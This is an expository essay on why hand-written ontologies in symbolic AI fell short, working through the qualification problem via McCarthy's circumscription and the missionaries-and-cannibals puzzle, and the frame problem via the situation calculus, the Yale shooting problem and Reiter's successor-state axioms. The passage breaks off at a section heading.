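# Why hand-written world ontologies failed, and what learned representations inherit from that failure

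## What a hand-written ontology is and why reasoning programs needed one

In artificial intelligence, an ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that a system uses to describe the world. An ontology for a kitchen robot might contain cups, tables and liquids, the property of being full, and the relation of one thing resting on another. An ontology is hand-written if people chose its categories and typed them into the program as symbols. Symbolic AI programs needed one because they reasoned by applying explicit rules to explicit statements, and both had to be written in terms the program already had. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) dates the prominence of this approach from the 1950s to the mid-1980s. The neural networks that have since replaced it also describe the world internally, but in terms that nobody typed in. People who want to instruct or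 check a trained model have to use human categories, so it matters in practice whether the old difficulties disappeared or came back in another form.

The word "ontology" comes from philosophy. Smith (2003), in *Ontology*, describes the discipline as the science of what is, and its goal as a definitive and complete classification of everything that exists. Two philosophers coined the name independently in 1613, although the practice dates back to Aristotle. Engineers use the word more modestly, and most people in the field cite the computer scientist Tom Gruber's definition, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". This amounts to a written inventory of what a program should treat as existing, with definitions of the terms and limits on how they may combine. Gruber (2008), in *Ontology*, stresses that such an inventory is an artifact designed for a purpose.

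The two senses differ in what counts as a mistake. A philosopher's ontology is wrong if it leaves out a kind of being, while an engineer's may leave out almost everything without being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* gives the example of two programs about drugs. One that guards against harmful interactions may need few concepts from chemistry, while one that helps chemists synthesize drugs may not represent interactions. Neither omission is a defect as long as each program is used only for its own task.

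### A cup on a table

Suppose a program is to answer questions about a cup on a table. A camera supplies a grid of brightness values. The grid carries no label saying "cup", and the rules of logic have no purchase on it, since they apply to sentences. Somebody has to produce the sentences and, before that, decide what words they may contain. Say the builder settles on three names, cup1, table1 and floor1, and two relations (logicians call the symbols for these predicates). On(x, y) is to mean that x rests directly on y, and Above(x, y) that x is higher than y. The builder looks at the kitchen and types two facts:

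```
On(cup1, table1)
On(table1, floor1)
```

Then come two rules. The sign ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies":

```
∀x ∀y (On(x, y) → Above(x, y))
∀x ∀y ∀z (Above(x, y) ∧ Above(y, z) → Above(x, z))
```

The program can now put cup1 and table1 into the first rule to get Above(cup1, table1), and table1 and floor1 into the same rule to get Above(table1, floor1). The second rule combines these results into Above(cup1, floor1), a sentence that nobody typed. This is inference, which *What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) defines as any way to get new expressions from old. The stored facts and rules make up the knowledge base. The part of the program that applies them is the inference engine, and it contains nothing about cups or tables. Much of the attraction lay in that separation, because the program's builders only had to add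 sentences to expand its knowledge base.

Without the two predicates, though, the engine has nothing to reason about. Even with them, it cannot infer whether coffee will spill if the cup tips over, because the builder supplied no terms for liquid, fullness or tipping. A better logic would not help. As Davis and colleagues point out, logic commits its user to seeing the world as individual things with relations between them, but it does not specify which things or relations.

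A program could do without such categories and store whole statements, but it would then need a separate rule for every individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a textbook case. If "Socrates is a man" is one indivisible statement, S, and "Socrates is mortal" is another, M, then the rule "S implies M" covers only Socrates. With predicates, two rules are enough: every man is an organism, and every organism is mortal. These rules apply even to people the builder has never heard of. General knowledge requires general terms, which is why reasoning programs needed an ontology before they could reason.

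The builder must also decide which of the chosen terms apply to each situation, and ordinary language is a poor guide. If a cup sits on a saucer on a table, English speakers can still say the cup is on the table. But On was supposed to mean direct contact, so the correct entry is that the cup is on the saucer and the saucer is on the table. English speakers also say that a picture is on a wall. If the builder therefore enters On(picture1, wall1), the program will use a valid step to reach the false conclusion that the picture is above the wall.

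In the 1993 paper, Davis and colleagues make a broader argument about such errors. Only the thing itself is a complete copy of itself, so every representation leaves something out. Careful deduction cannot repair the omission; it can only guarantee that the deduction did not cause the error. They conclude that any system that reasons about the natural world for long enough, and broadly enough, will reach false conclusions. That seems right, but it is true of every representation, whoever or whatever produced it, so it cannot by itself count against hand-written ones.

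"What Is a Knowledge Representation?" compares choosing a representation to putting on "a strong pair of glasses", which sharpens part of the world and blurs the rest. For example, engineers usually describe an electronic circuit as connected components, with signals that arrive instantly. For other purposes, they have to treat a resistor in the same circuit as an extended medium through which a wave travels at finite speed. The question of how long a signal takes to cross the resistor makes sense only in the second description, so a program given only the first cannot represent it.

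### Training in place of typing

A neural network, by contrast, learns from examples. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in a picture or a piece of text as numbers and outputs a prediction. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Before training, the predictions are useless. Training measures how far a prediction is from the desired answer, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

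Back-propagation is the standard way to calculate those nudges. Rumelhart et al. (1986) described it in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* and focused on the network's hidden units, which belong to neither the input nor the desired output. As the weights change, these units come to represent important features of the task, even though no one specifies what they should represent. A trained model's learned representation is the set of internal numerical states that it uses to describe its input and to which no one assigned meanings.

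A language model given the sentence about the cup converts each word, or fragment of a word, into a long list of numbers, which every layer then changes. Something in those numbers may well serve the same function as On did in the logic program, but the model has no explicit line such as On(cup1, table1), and no manual lists which numbers to look at.

In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton compare the logical tradition with neural networks. In the logical tradition, a symbol has no internal structure and gets its meaning entirely from its relations to other symbols. A neural network represents the symbol as a vector, a list of numbers, and vectors can be more or less similar. If training has given Tuesday and Thursday very similar vectors, the network will tend to treat them the same way. The writer of a hand-written ontology would have to declare both of them weekdays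 and then write a rule about weekdays. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton regard this automatic generalization as the main advantage of vectors. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so they are not neutral judges of that advantage, but the difference in mechanism exists regardless of their opinion.

People still choose a learned system's training data and measure of error, and often its permitted answers too. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a deep network almost halved the error rate in recognizing objects. It had to sort photographs into a thousand categories, after training on more than a million images that people had labelled. People had also drawn up the list of categories by hand, as they did in symbolic AI, but nobody specified what the layers between photograph and label should detect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says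 that language models likewise form their strategies for solving problems during training, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us", the developers.

### Four questions

A logic program and a neural network have so little machinery in common that a direct comparison is awkward. It becomes easier if one puts the same questions to both:

1. Who chose the categories?
2. Who or what sorts a situation into them?
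3. What happens to a situation that they do not fit?
4. Can people tell what the system's categories mean?

The builder took a minute to choose the categories for the cup on the table. A larger program requires several layers of choices. Davis and colleagues describe these layers in INTERNIST, an early program for medical diagnosis. Its builders decided to treat diagnosis as matching a patient against typical cases, then decided that the typical cases would be diseases, grouped mainly by organ system. They also had to decide which conditions to enter as diseases. Physicians dispute whether alcoholism or chronic fatigue syndrome belongs on such a list, so whoever fills it in takes a side. Responsibility is harder to locate with a trained network, because people supply the data and the target, but training determines the rest by adjusting the weights.

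Sorting is easy to overlook because the builder of a hand-written system does so much of it before the program starts. The builder saw that the grid of brightness values showed a cup, noticed what the cup was resting on, ignored the pattern on the tablecloth, and typed one short sentence. A network that takes the grid as input has to do this sorting itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways an ontology can go wrong. It may commit its users to something false, such as a flat Earth, or it may omit something they need, such as a way to represent time. Omissions are harder to notice. For example, a magnet may hold a steel cup to the underside of a shelf. If the only relation of support the builder supplied is "rests on", the fact is either left out of the knowledge base or entered under the wrong relation, and the program does not detect that anything is missing.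 A neural network likewise turns any input, however strange, into internal numbers and an output, and a fluent output is no evidence that the input resembled anything in training. Systems that fail sharply, often without warning, on cases their builders or training data did not cover are usually called brittle. Bengio and colleagues also applied the word to learned systems, writing that those trained on human labels or rewards were often brittle outside their narrow domain.

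The last question is not trivial even for a hand-written ontology, whose symbols are words, because the program makes no use of what the words mean. If On is replaced with P17 throughout the knowledge base, the program draws the same inferences as before. It has only the pattern of rules in which the symbol appears; the rest of the meaning is in the head of the person who chose the name. People who choose these names tend to overestimate how much they convey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to someone who taps out the rhythm of a song and cannot see why listeners fail to recognize the tune, an effect that Newton documented in a 1990 psychological study. A learned representation has no names, even misleading ones, so its readers must work out what the numbers represent. If the model's internal categories do not correspond simply to human ones, a situation known as ontology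 mismatch, there may be no short answer.

### What "failed" means

Ontologies vary in scope. A domain ontology covers one subject, such as surgery or accounting. An upper ontology contains the general categories that many subjects share, such as physical object, process, quantity and time. The most ambitious projects aimed to write down, in a single framework, the common sense that people bring to every subject. The best-known attempt is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, called it a "universal schema" and suggested that it could serve as a standard ontology underneath the World Wide Web and electronic commerce. Most of the knowledge Cyc was meant to hold is too obvious for anyone to print, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat.

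Hand-written ontologies failed in that none has given a program the general common sense to deal with everyday situations as they come, and none has become the common standard. Smith reported in 2003 that information scientists had largely abandoned the project of a single ontology, even one confined to the topmost categories. Smith's verdict is about getting many groups of database designers to adopt the same vocabulary. A project could achieve that without giving a machine common sense, or the reverse, but Cyc aimed to do both.

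This report does not count hand-written ontologies with narrower purposes as failures. Smith found that work on them was flourishing, and thought that fields such as medicine and air traffic control needed standard terms as urgently as ever. The web now relies partly on systems related to Cyc. Ramanathan Guha, one of Cyc's key developers, went on to create Schema.org, a vocabulary that search-engine companies coordinate and website owners use to label what their pages describe. Like Cyc, it puts every category under a universal class named Thing, but Provo explains that it is meant to describe objects and their attributes and does not attempt common sense. Wikidata, the database that developed alongside Wikipedia, has a similarly limited purpose and has become vast. Work on Cyc also continued, and in 2022 Cycorp, the company that owns it, was still hiring ontology engineers.

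## Crossing a river: the qualification problem

In a puzzle popular in early AI research, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries there will die. A computer can easily work out how to get all six across safely once somebody has described the puzzle in suitable terms. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who wanted programs to store knowledge as sentences of logic, thought that describing the puzzle was the part worth studying.

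### Three numbers

In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), Saul Amarel compared several ways of representing the missionaries and cannibals puzzle in a program. The most literal one names every person and records where each of them is. But the rules depend only on how many people of each kind are on a bank. Since the total of each kind is fixed, the numbers on the starting bank also determine those on the far bank. Amarel could therefore describe any stage of the journey with three numbers: the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank.

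The puzzle starts at 331 and should end at 000. A crossing moves one or two people and changes the last number. A state with m missionaries and c cannibals on the starting bank is safe there if m = 0 or m ≥ c, and the same test applies to the 3 − m missionaries and 3 − c cannibals on the far side. One solution takes eleven crossings:

```
331 → 220 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000
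```

The solution begins with a missionary and a cannibal rowing over and the missionary bringing the boat back. If the program tracks only the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, some of them illegal. If it tracks six named people and a boat, each on one of two banks, there are 2⁷ = 128. Amarel noted that a program can try every possibility, whereas people tend to get stuck at the sixth crossing, which takes two passengers back to the starting bank.

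In *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), McCarthy asked how one gets from the English text to the three numbers. Before the search starts, a person has to decide that missionaries are interchangeable, that the width of the river is irrelevant, and that the boat is always at one bank or the other. Amarel both chose the categories and sorted the situation into them. Even the expression 3 − m contains part of the solution, because, as McCarthy pointed out in *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003), it relies on a law of conservation of missionaries that the puzzle does not state.

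The 1978 notes include an attempt at a more faithful translation into logic, with a set of three missionaries, a set of three cannibals, a boat of capacity two, and a predicate for unacceptable situations. McCarthy asked whether it only translated the English or whether the translator had added an idea of how to solve the puzzle. He also asked whether a program with ordinary knowledge of the world could find the solution from it. He judged the attempt defective on both counts.

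### The bridge upstream

McCarthy (1980) argued in *Circumscription* that the three numbers do not follow even from a good translation combined with the common-sense facts about boats and rivers. Someone given the puzzle might suggest walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. If you reply that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver can answer that it doesn't say there isn't one, which is true of both the English and the logic. If you add a sentence ruling out bridges, the solver can propose a helicopter. If you rule out helicopters, the solver can propose a winged horse, or having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row.

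Eventually you give up and tell the solver the answer. The solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. You revise the puzzle again, and the solver suggests that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat.

Each new sentence rules out only one possibility, and the solver can draw on anything in the world, so there is always another to rule out. A blanket statement that the boat is the only way across and that nothing can go wrong with it would end the argument. McCarthy called this cheating, because people solve the puzzle without such help, and the only wording without loopholes might amount to dictating Amarel's encoding in English. The blanket statement is also impractical, because a program with general common sense needs a rule about boats that it can use on real rivers, where boats do sink.

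McCarthy tried to write a rule for crossing water by boat in a 1977 lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. If a boat is at one point on the shore, things get into it, someone propels it to another point, and the things get out, then they will be at the second point. As stated, the rule is false for a boat with a leak. One can add exceptions, but a critic can then insist on another, such as that a passing hawk must not drop a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. McCarthy used the term "qualification problem" for the impossibility of listing every condition that must hold for an action to succeed.

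In the best-known example, turning a car's key starts the engine provided that the tank has fuel, the battery and wiring work, and there is no potato in the tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), also credit the potato to McCarthy. Inspecting the car first does not solve the problem. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, asks how a driver who has just checked the tailpipe can be sure that nothing blocks it during the walk to the car's front door.

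Ginsberg and Smith found three difficulties here. The ontology may have no terms for some of the conditions. Even if it has the terms, writing down all the conditions may be infeasible. And even with a complete list, the program might take too long to check every condition before each drive.

### Jumping to the conclusion that the boat works

People deal with this by assuming that the boat is fine until they learn otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot imitate them because it is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from a set of sentences still follows after you add more. McCarthy needed default reasoning, also called nonmonotonic reasoning, which lets a reasoner withdraw a conclusion after learning more. In his version, called circumscription, the reasoner conjectures that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts.

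The 1980 paper applies this to whatever "prevents" the use of a boat. A few years later, McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, introduced an all-purpose predicate, *ab*, for "abnormal". With ¬ for "not", a small knowledge base might read:

```
∀x (Boat(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → CanCross(x))
∀x (Leaks(x) → Ab(x))
Boat(boat1)
```

A boat can cross unless it is abnormal, anything that leaks is abnormal, and boat1 is a boat. Ordinary logic gets no further, since nothing here says that boat1 is normal. Circumscription adds a formula. Write A(P) for some facts about a property P, and A(Q) for the same facts with another property, Q, in its place. Then:

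```
A(Q) ∧ ∀x (Q(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Q(x))
```

The formula makes P as small as the facts allow. If Q also fits the facts, and everything that is Q is P, then everything that is P is also Q.

Let P be Ab, A be the second line of the knowledge base, and Q be Leaks. Then A(Q) becomes "whatever leaks, leaks", which is true. The other condition, that whatever leaks is abnormal, is the second line itself. The formula therefore implies that whatever is abnormal leaks, so a leak is the only thing that could be wrong.

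The next step is to circumscribe Leaks. The facts don't imply that anything leaks, so they would still hold if Leaks were replaced by a property that nothing has. Using that property as Q in the formula shows that nothing leaks. Therefore boat1 does not leak, it is not abnormal, and by the first line it can cross.

Then someone reports a leak, and Leaks(boat1) goes into the knowledge base. The program can no longer assume that nothing is abnormal. The smallest set of abnormal things that fits the facts now contains only boat1, so the first line no longer applies to it, and the program withdraws CanCross(boat1). It does not conclude that the boat can't cross, which seems right, because the boat might still make it across if someone bails.

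Circumscription removes the bridge and the helicopter in the same way, since nothing in the puzzle requires them to exist. The boat remains usable even though the puzzle doesn't mention oars, because McCarthy's rule is that a boat can be used unless something is wrong with it. Missing oars would count as something wrong, and circumscription rules that out too, since the facts do not require it. If the text did mention a bridge, the program could no longer conclude that there was none. McCarthy added that someone who met these six people at a real river would treat the result as a hypothesis and look around.

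Raymond Reiter's default logic, also published in 1980, reaches similar conclusions using special rules, under which a reasoner assumes that nothing disables the action if that assumption is consistent with its other beliefs. Neither method always gives a definite answer. Doyle's *Circumscription and Implicit Definability* (1985) discusses a knowledge base containing only the statement that one or the other of two objects is a block. Circumscription implies that there is exactly one block, but not which object it is. Similarly, if we know only that one of two boats leaks, we can't use circumscription to work out which.

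### A category for whatever is wrong

McCarthy acknowledged that for the rule to work, the ontology must include "something wrong with the boat" as a category, alongside boats and rivers. He wrote that some philosophers and scientists would be reluctant to include such things, but that ordinary language allows them. He challenged the doubters to express the sentence "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in their own formalism.

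The category lets a program accept a warning that boat1 is abnormal without knowing the cause. But Ab, like On in the kitchen, is only a symbol to the program. McCarthy conceded that, read literally, the rule means only that a tool can be used unless it can't. The rule is useful because it prompts the program to form a plan.

A builder still has to write the rules that give Ab its content, and can write the one about leaks only after thinking of leaks. Suppose a lookout reports a sea monster. If the ontology has no term for monsters, the report cannot enter the knowledge base. If it has the term but no rule linking monsters to Ab, the report can be entered, but the program still concludes that the boat works. Circumscription means the program doesn't have to prove that each known obstacle is absent, but it doesn't help with obstacles that nobody connected with boats. The annoying solver was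 mostly good at recognizing obstacles of that second kind.

The choice of terms also affects the guesses. McCarthy noted that one can describe the same stack of blocks using the relation "on", the relation "above", or heights and positions, and that circumscription gives different results for each. So the ontology affects both what a program can express and what it assumes when it has no information.

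Every object is abnormal in some way, but a boat with ugly paint should still float. The 1984 paper therefore applies *ab* to aspects of things, so that a boat can be abnormal in its colour and normal in its ability to cross water. McCarthy thought these abstract aspects were unintuitive and called that "somewhat a blemish on the theory".

### Would probabilities do better?

In 1980 McCarthy gave two reasons for not simply treating a bridge as improbable. The first was that the whole situation, cannibals included, has no probability, so it makes little sense to ask for the probability of a bridge given the situation. The second and more important reason was that people think of the normal interpretation before any bridges or sea monsters occur to them, without setting up a sample space, the list of possible outcomes over which probabilities are distributed. In 1984 he added that the probabilities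 are often unavailable, and that with circumscription one can add new cases without changing the axioms.

The objection that the situation has no probability is weak. People bet on one-off events, and many statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which one can have about the cannibals too. The objection about the sample space is stronger, because a program cannot assign a number to a possibility it cannot represent. But a defender of probability can borrow McCarthy's own device and add one catch-all outcome, "something else goes wrong", which is no vaguer than Ab, and give it a probability of, say, one percent.

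Probabilities can also weigh evidence, which McCarthy acknowledged that circumscription does not do. He said his method suits snap decisions. Thielscher's paper contains a good test, which he credits to Erik Sandewall. You park in a neighbourhood with a known "tail pipe marauder", who may put a potato in your tailpipe while you wait. A method that assumes there is no obstacle unless it can prove one will predict that the car starts, which is reckless. Thielscher's own method draws no conclusion either way, which is sound but doesn't help you decide whether to call a taxi. If you know that the marauder gets to about one parked car in three, you can put the chance of a clear tailpipe at about two in three.

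McCarthy was right that something has to supply the possibilities before anyone can assign probabilities to them. But that is no reason to avoid probabilities once the possibilities are supplied, and the objection applies equally to circumscription, which needs the same possibilities before it can assume they don't occur.

### Repairs

Ginsberg and Smith tried to reduce the work of writing and checking the conditions. Suppose a rule says that an object at the destination disables a move. If a rod joins that object to the one you are moving, the object at the destination will slide out of the way, so the rule needs an exception. If a third object blocks the slide, the exception needs its own exception. Ginsberg and Smith replaced the list of disabling conditions with a few general constraints, such as that no two blocks can be in the same place, or that no engine runs with a blocked exhaust.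 The program works out the result of an action while ignoring the relevant constraint, then checks whether the result violates it. If turning the key would leave the engine running with a potato in the tailpipe, the result violates the exhaust constraint, so the program concludes that the car will not start. When nothing prevents the action, this check adds almost nothing to the computation needed to work out the result. A full list of disabling conditions can grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain.

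The constraint does not determine whether the potato stops the engine or the engine blows out the potato. Ginsberg and Smith remark that a potato in the nozzle would hardly keep the space shuttle on the ground. The builder therefore has to specify which constraints can block each action. Some obstacles, such as a robot's inability to lift a whole stack of objects, do not follow from any constraint in the system and still need separate entries. Ginsberg and Smith also explicitly set aside conditions that the ontology has no terms for, which include the sea monster.

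Thielscher found an error in the policy of assuming as few abnormalities as possible. In his example, someone tries to put a potato in a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the car. The car should not start, but two outcomes satisfy the policy. Either the potato goes in and the engine fails, or the potato does not go in, perhaps because it is too heavy, and the engine starts. The policy ignores causes, so it gives no reason to prefer the first outcome. The Yale shooting problem, a similar puzzle about a loaded gun, had already exposed the same flaw in work on the frame problem.

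Thielscher fixes this by assuming normality only at the outset and letting actions change it. Putting the potato in causes a clog, and the clog causes the engine to fail, so the program no longer treats the failure as a strange event that it should avoid assuming. If the car fails for no apparent reason, the program can infer a known cause, such as a flat battery or engine trouble. If no known cause explains the failure, the program uses a category of "miraculous" disqualifications as a last resort. Thielscher says that speed remains a problem. To justify assuming that the car will start, a standard reasoning system must consider and rule out every listed obstacle, which defaults were supposed to make unnecessary. He suggested that some parallel architecture might avoid this, but did not provide one.

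In 2003 McCarthy returned to the puzzle with about twenty variations. In one, there is a single oar on each bank, and two people need both oars to cross together. In another, three missionaries can convert a lone cannibal. In a third, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk across. A person can understand each change from one added sentence. Amarel's three numbers cannot represent an oar. Even in a more flexible logical version, someone who knew exactly how the rule about the boat's capacity was worded had to rewrite it so that it didn't count Jesus. McCarthy called this "education by brain surgery", and admitted that he did not know how to write a version that could handle even most of the variations.

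## Painting and moving a block: the frame problem

Even when an action succeeds, a program still has to work out what the world is like afterwards. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to prove that someone can start a telephone conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. They assumed, among other things, that the caller had a telephone and that the other person was at home. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that either fact would still be true after the caller looked up the number. McCarthy and Hayes added the missing assumption by hand and called such additions "quite ad hoc". They used the name "frame problem" for the general difficulty of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

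### Two rules and a missing conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, illustrates the problem with one object and two actions. Let the object be a block, which people can paint or move. McCarthy and Hayes's notation, the situation calculus, treats history as a series of situations, each a complete state of the universe at one instant. Every changeable fact carries the name of the situation in which it holds, and result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. Two rules describe what the actions do:

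```
∀x ∀c ∀s Colour(x, c, result(paint(x, c), s))
∀x ∀p ∀s Position(x, p, result(move(x, p), s))
```

Under one rule, painting an object a certain colour gives it that colour. Under another, moving an object to a place puts it there. A block starts out red and in the house (situation S0). Someone paints it blue (S1), then moves it to the garden (S2). The painting rule gives Colour(block, blue, S1), and the moving rule gives Position(block, garden, S2), but the two rules together don't imply Colour(block, blue, S2). A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every possible world where the premises are true, and both rules are true in a world where moving a block turns it green.

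To exclude such worlds, the builder can add frame axioms, which state what an action does not change:

```
∀x ∀c ∀p ∀s (Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, result(move(x, p), s)))
∀x ∀c ∀p ∀s (Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, result(paint(x, c), s)))
```

Now the program can infer that a block that is blue in S1 is still blue in S2. A second block would require more axioms, because the program would also need to infer that painting one block does not change the colour of the other.

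Most actions leave most properties alone, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms. If a household robot's ontology has 100 actions and 200 properties, and each action changes two properties, then only 200 of the 20,000 action-property pairs are effects, and the other 19,800 need frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in lecture slides on knowledge representation, double the estimate, because a property that stays true and one that stays false need separate axioms. They point out that picking things up, using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada all leave an object's colour unchanged, and somebody has to think of and enter each of these facts. If the builder later adds a property such as being clean, nearly all 100 actions need a new axiom about it.

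### The law of inertia

People seem to manage with one general assumption, that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence that it changed. Shanahan calls this the common sense law of inertia. McCarthy and Hayes similarly suggested attaching properties to a "frame", describing only the ones an action changes, and presuming the rest stay the same. They compared this to a programming language, in which giving one variable a new value does not change the others.

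The law has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, moving a block does change its colour if it lands in a pot of paint. McCarthy therefore turned to default reasoning, and in 1984 proposed a single axiom for every fact f, event e and situation s:

```
∀f ∀e ∀s (T(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s)))
```

T(f, s) means that condition f is true in situation s. Ab(f, e, s) means that there is something abnormal about f when event e happens in s, so f may stop being true. Circumscription assumes as few abnormalities as the facts allow, and it was supposed to replace the thousands of frame axioms. McCarthy applied the idea to blocks that people can move and paint. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that it gave unwanted results even there.

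### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found a much simpler example of the same failure. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots a person whom later accounts call Fred. Besides the law of inertia, the knowledge base contains three axioms:

```
T(Alive, S0)
∀s T(Loaded, result(load, s))
∀s (T(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, shoot, s) ∧ T(Dead, result(shoot, s)))
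```

Fred is alive at the start, and loading the gun makes it loaded. If the gun is loaded, firing it kills Fred, and his being alive counts as abnormal with respect to the shot. No axiom mentions waiting, because Hanks and McDermott wanted the law of inertia to cover it.

Reasoning forward gives the expected result. Nothing suggests that loading the gun harms Fred, so by default he is still alive in S1, with the gun loaded. Nothing suggests that waiting changes anything, so both facts carry over to S2. The third axiom then applies and Fred dies, which counts as one abnormality.

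The program could instead start at the end and assume that Fred's being alive is normal with respect to the shot. By the third axiom, the gun cannot have been loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. This sequence also involves one abnormality.

| Situation | If Fred dies | If Fred survives |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Alive | Alive |
| S1, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
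| S2, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The abnormality | The shot ends Fred's life | The wait unloads the gun |

Every version contains at least one abnormality, because without one the gun would still be loaded in S2, and the third axiom would then produce one. Circumscription therefore does not favor either column, and it permits only conclusions that are true in both. The program can conclude only that Fred is either alive or dead after the shot. Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they replaced circumscription with each of two other default logics.

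The column in which Fred dies puts the abnormality as late as possible, and the logician Yoav Shoham proposed making that a rule. Hanks and McDermott agreed that the rule fits this story, but if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected more broadly that if a builder has to find the right rule for each subject and justify it separately, the rule is the real theory of the reasoning, and translating it into circumscription adds little. This objection seriously weakened the hope that one general-purpose default would be enough.

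Hayes did not think the unexpected answer was a mistake. In *Research methodology* (1998), an exchange between Shanahan and Hayes, he observed that if someone took a loaded gun behind a curtain and it later failed to fire, we would infer that the person had unloaded it there. The axioms likewise leave open what happens during "wait". We are sure that ordinary waiting does not unload a gun because we know that bullets are solid and do not pass through metal. If the gun were paper and the bullet ice, we would be less sure. Hayes wanted programs to have this knowledge instead of a general principle about change. He was probably right about where our confidence comes from. But his remedy requires much of the work that the law of inertia was meant to save, and it adds terms for solidity and containment to a program that only had to reason about a gun.

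### One axiom for each property

Other researchers gave up on defaults and listed the possible causes of each change. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, credits the approach to Andrew Haas, who proposed it in 1987 for a world in which one action follows another. In one such axiom, if a robot was holding an object and after an action no longer is, the action must have been putting the object down. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, combined causes and persistence in a successor-state axiom, one for each property F:

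```
F(x, result(a, s)) ↔ Starts(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬Ends(x, a, s))
```

The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and ∨ means "or". Starts and Ends are placeholders for the conditions under which an action makes F true or false. A thing has the property after an action if and only if the action gave it the property, or it had the property already and the action did not take it away. With ∃ for "there is", the axiom for colour is:

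```
Colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ↔
    a = paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))
```

When someone paints the block blue, the part before ∨ makes it blue in S1. Moving it to the garden doesn't paint it any color, and the block was already blue, so the rest of the axiom makes it blue in S2. The program reaches this conclusion in ordinary logic, without any assumption that it might have to withdraw. The same method determines what happens to Fred. If loading is the only action that affects whether the gun is loaded, the gun is still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills Fred.

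The robot with 100 actions and 200 properties now needs 200 successor-state axioms, one per property, instead of 200 effect axioms and 19,800 frame axioms. Reiter's method also uses one axiom per action to state when the action is possible, which brings the total to 300. The program also needs axioms stating that differently named actions are different. Without them, it could not rule out that moving the block to the garden is the same action as painting it red. There are 4,950 pairs of actions, but the axioms for them all follow one pattern, so a program can generate them.

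The saving depends on assuming that the builder has listed every way the property can change. If the colour axiom omits the pot of paint, the program will conclude that a blue block dropped into red paint is still blue. A report that the block is red would override a default, but it contradicts the successor-state axiom, so someone has to rewrite the axiom. In its simple form, the method also assumes that actions happen one at a time, that each has a definite result, and that nothing changes between actions. Paint that fades in the sun violates the last assumption.

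Indirect effects, known as ramifications, are another difficulty. Suppose someone moves the blue block to the garden with a small block resting on it. If the axiom for position mentions only moving the object itself, it implies that the small block is still in the house. The builder can add a clause about moving an object's support, but must then also think of boxes, trays and wheelbarrows. A general constraint that an object is wherever its support is would be shorter, but combined with default inertia it allows two outcomes. The small block either travels with the blue one or stays behind and no longer rests on it. The program again has to choose between two changes, as it did with Fred and the gun.

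*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which is how much the builder has to write, from the inferential frame problem, which is how much the program has to compute. Successor-state axioms solve only the representational problem. A robot that keeps its description of the world up to date would still have to apply the axioms to all 200 properties after every action, including the 198 that stayed the same.

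Later work dealt with many of these difficulties and made default rules workable again. Lifschitz points out that the Yale example did not use Reiter's own 1980 rule for inertia, under which a property persists if it is consistent to assume that it does. In the late 1980s, researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already worked in much the same way. In one of Lifschitz's examples, Alice is in a room, Bob enters, and a six-line program correctly lists both in the room afterwards. Such a program states effects as one-way rules, so it cannot infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded. Shanahan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved". That seems fair for programs whose builders can list the relevant actions and properties.

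### Knowing what to reconsider

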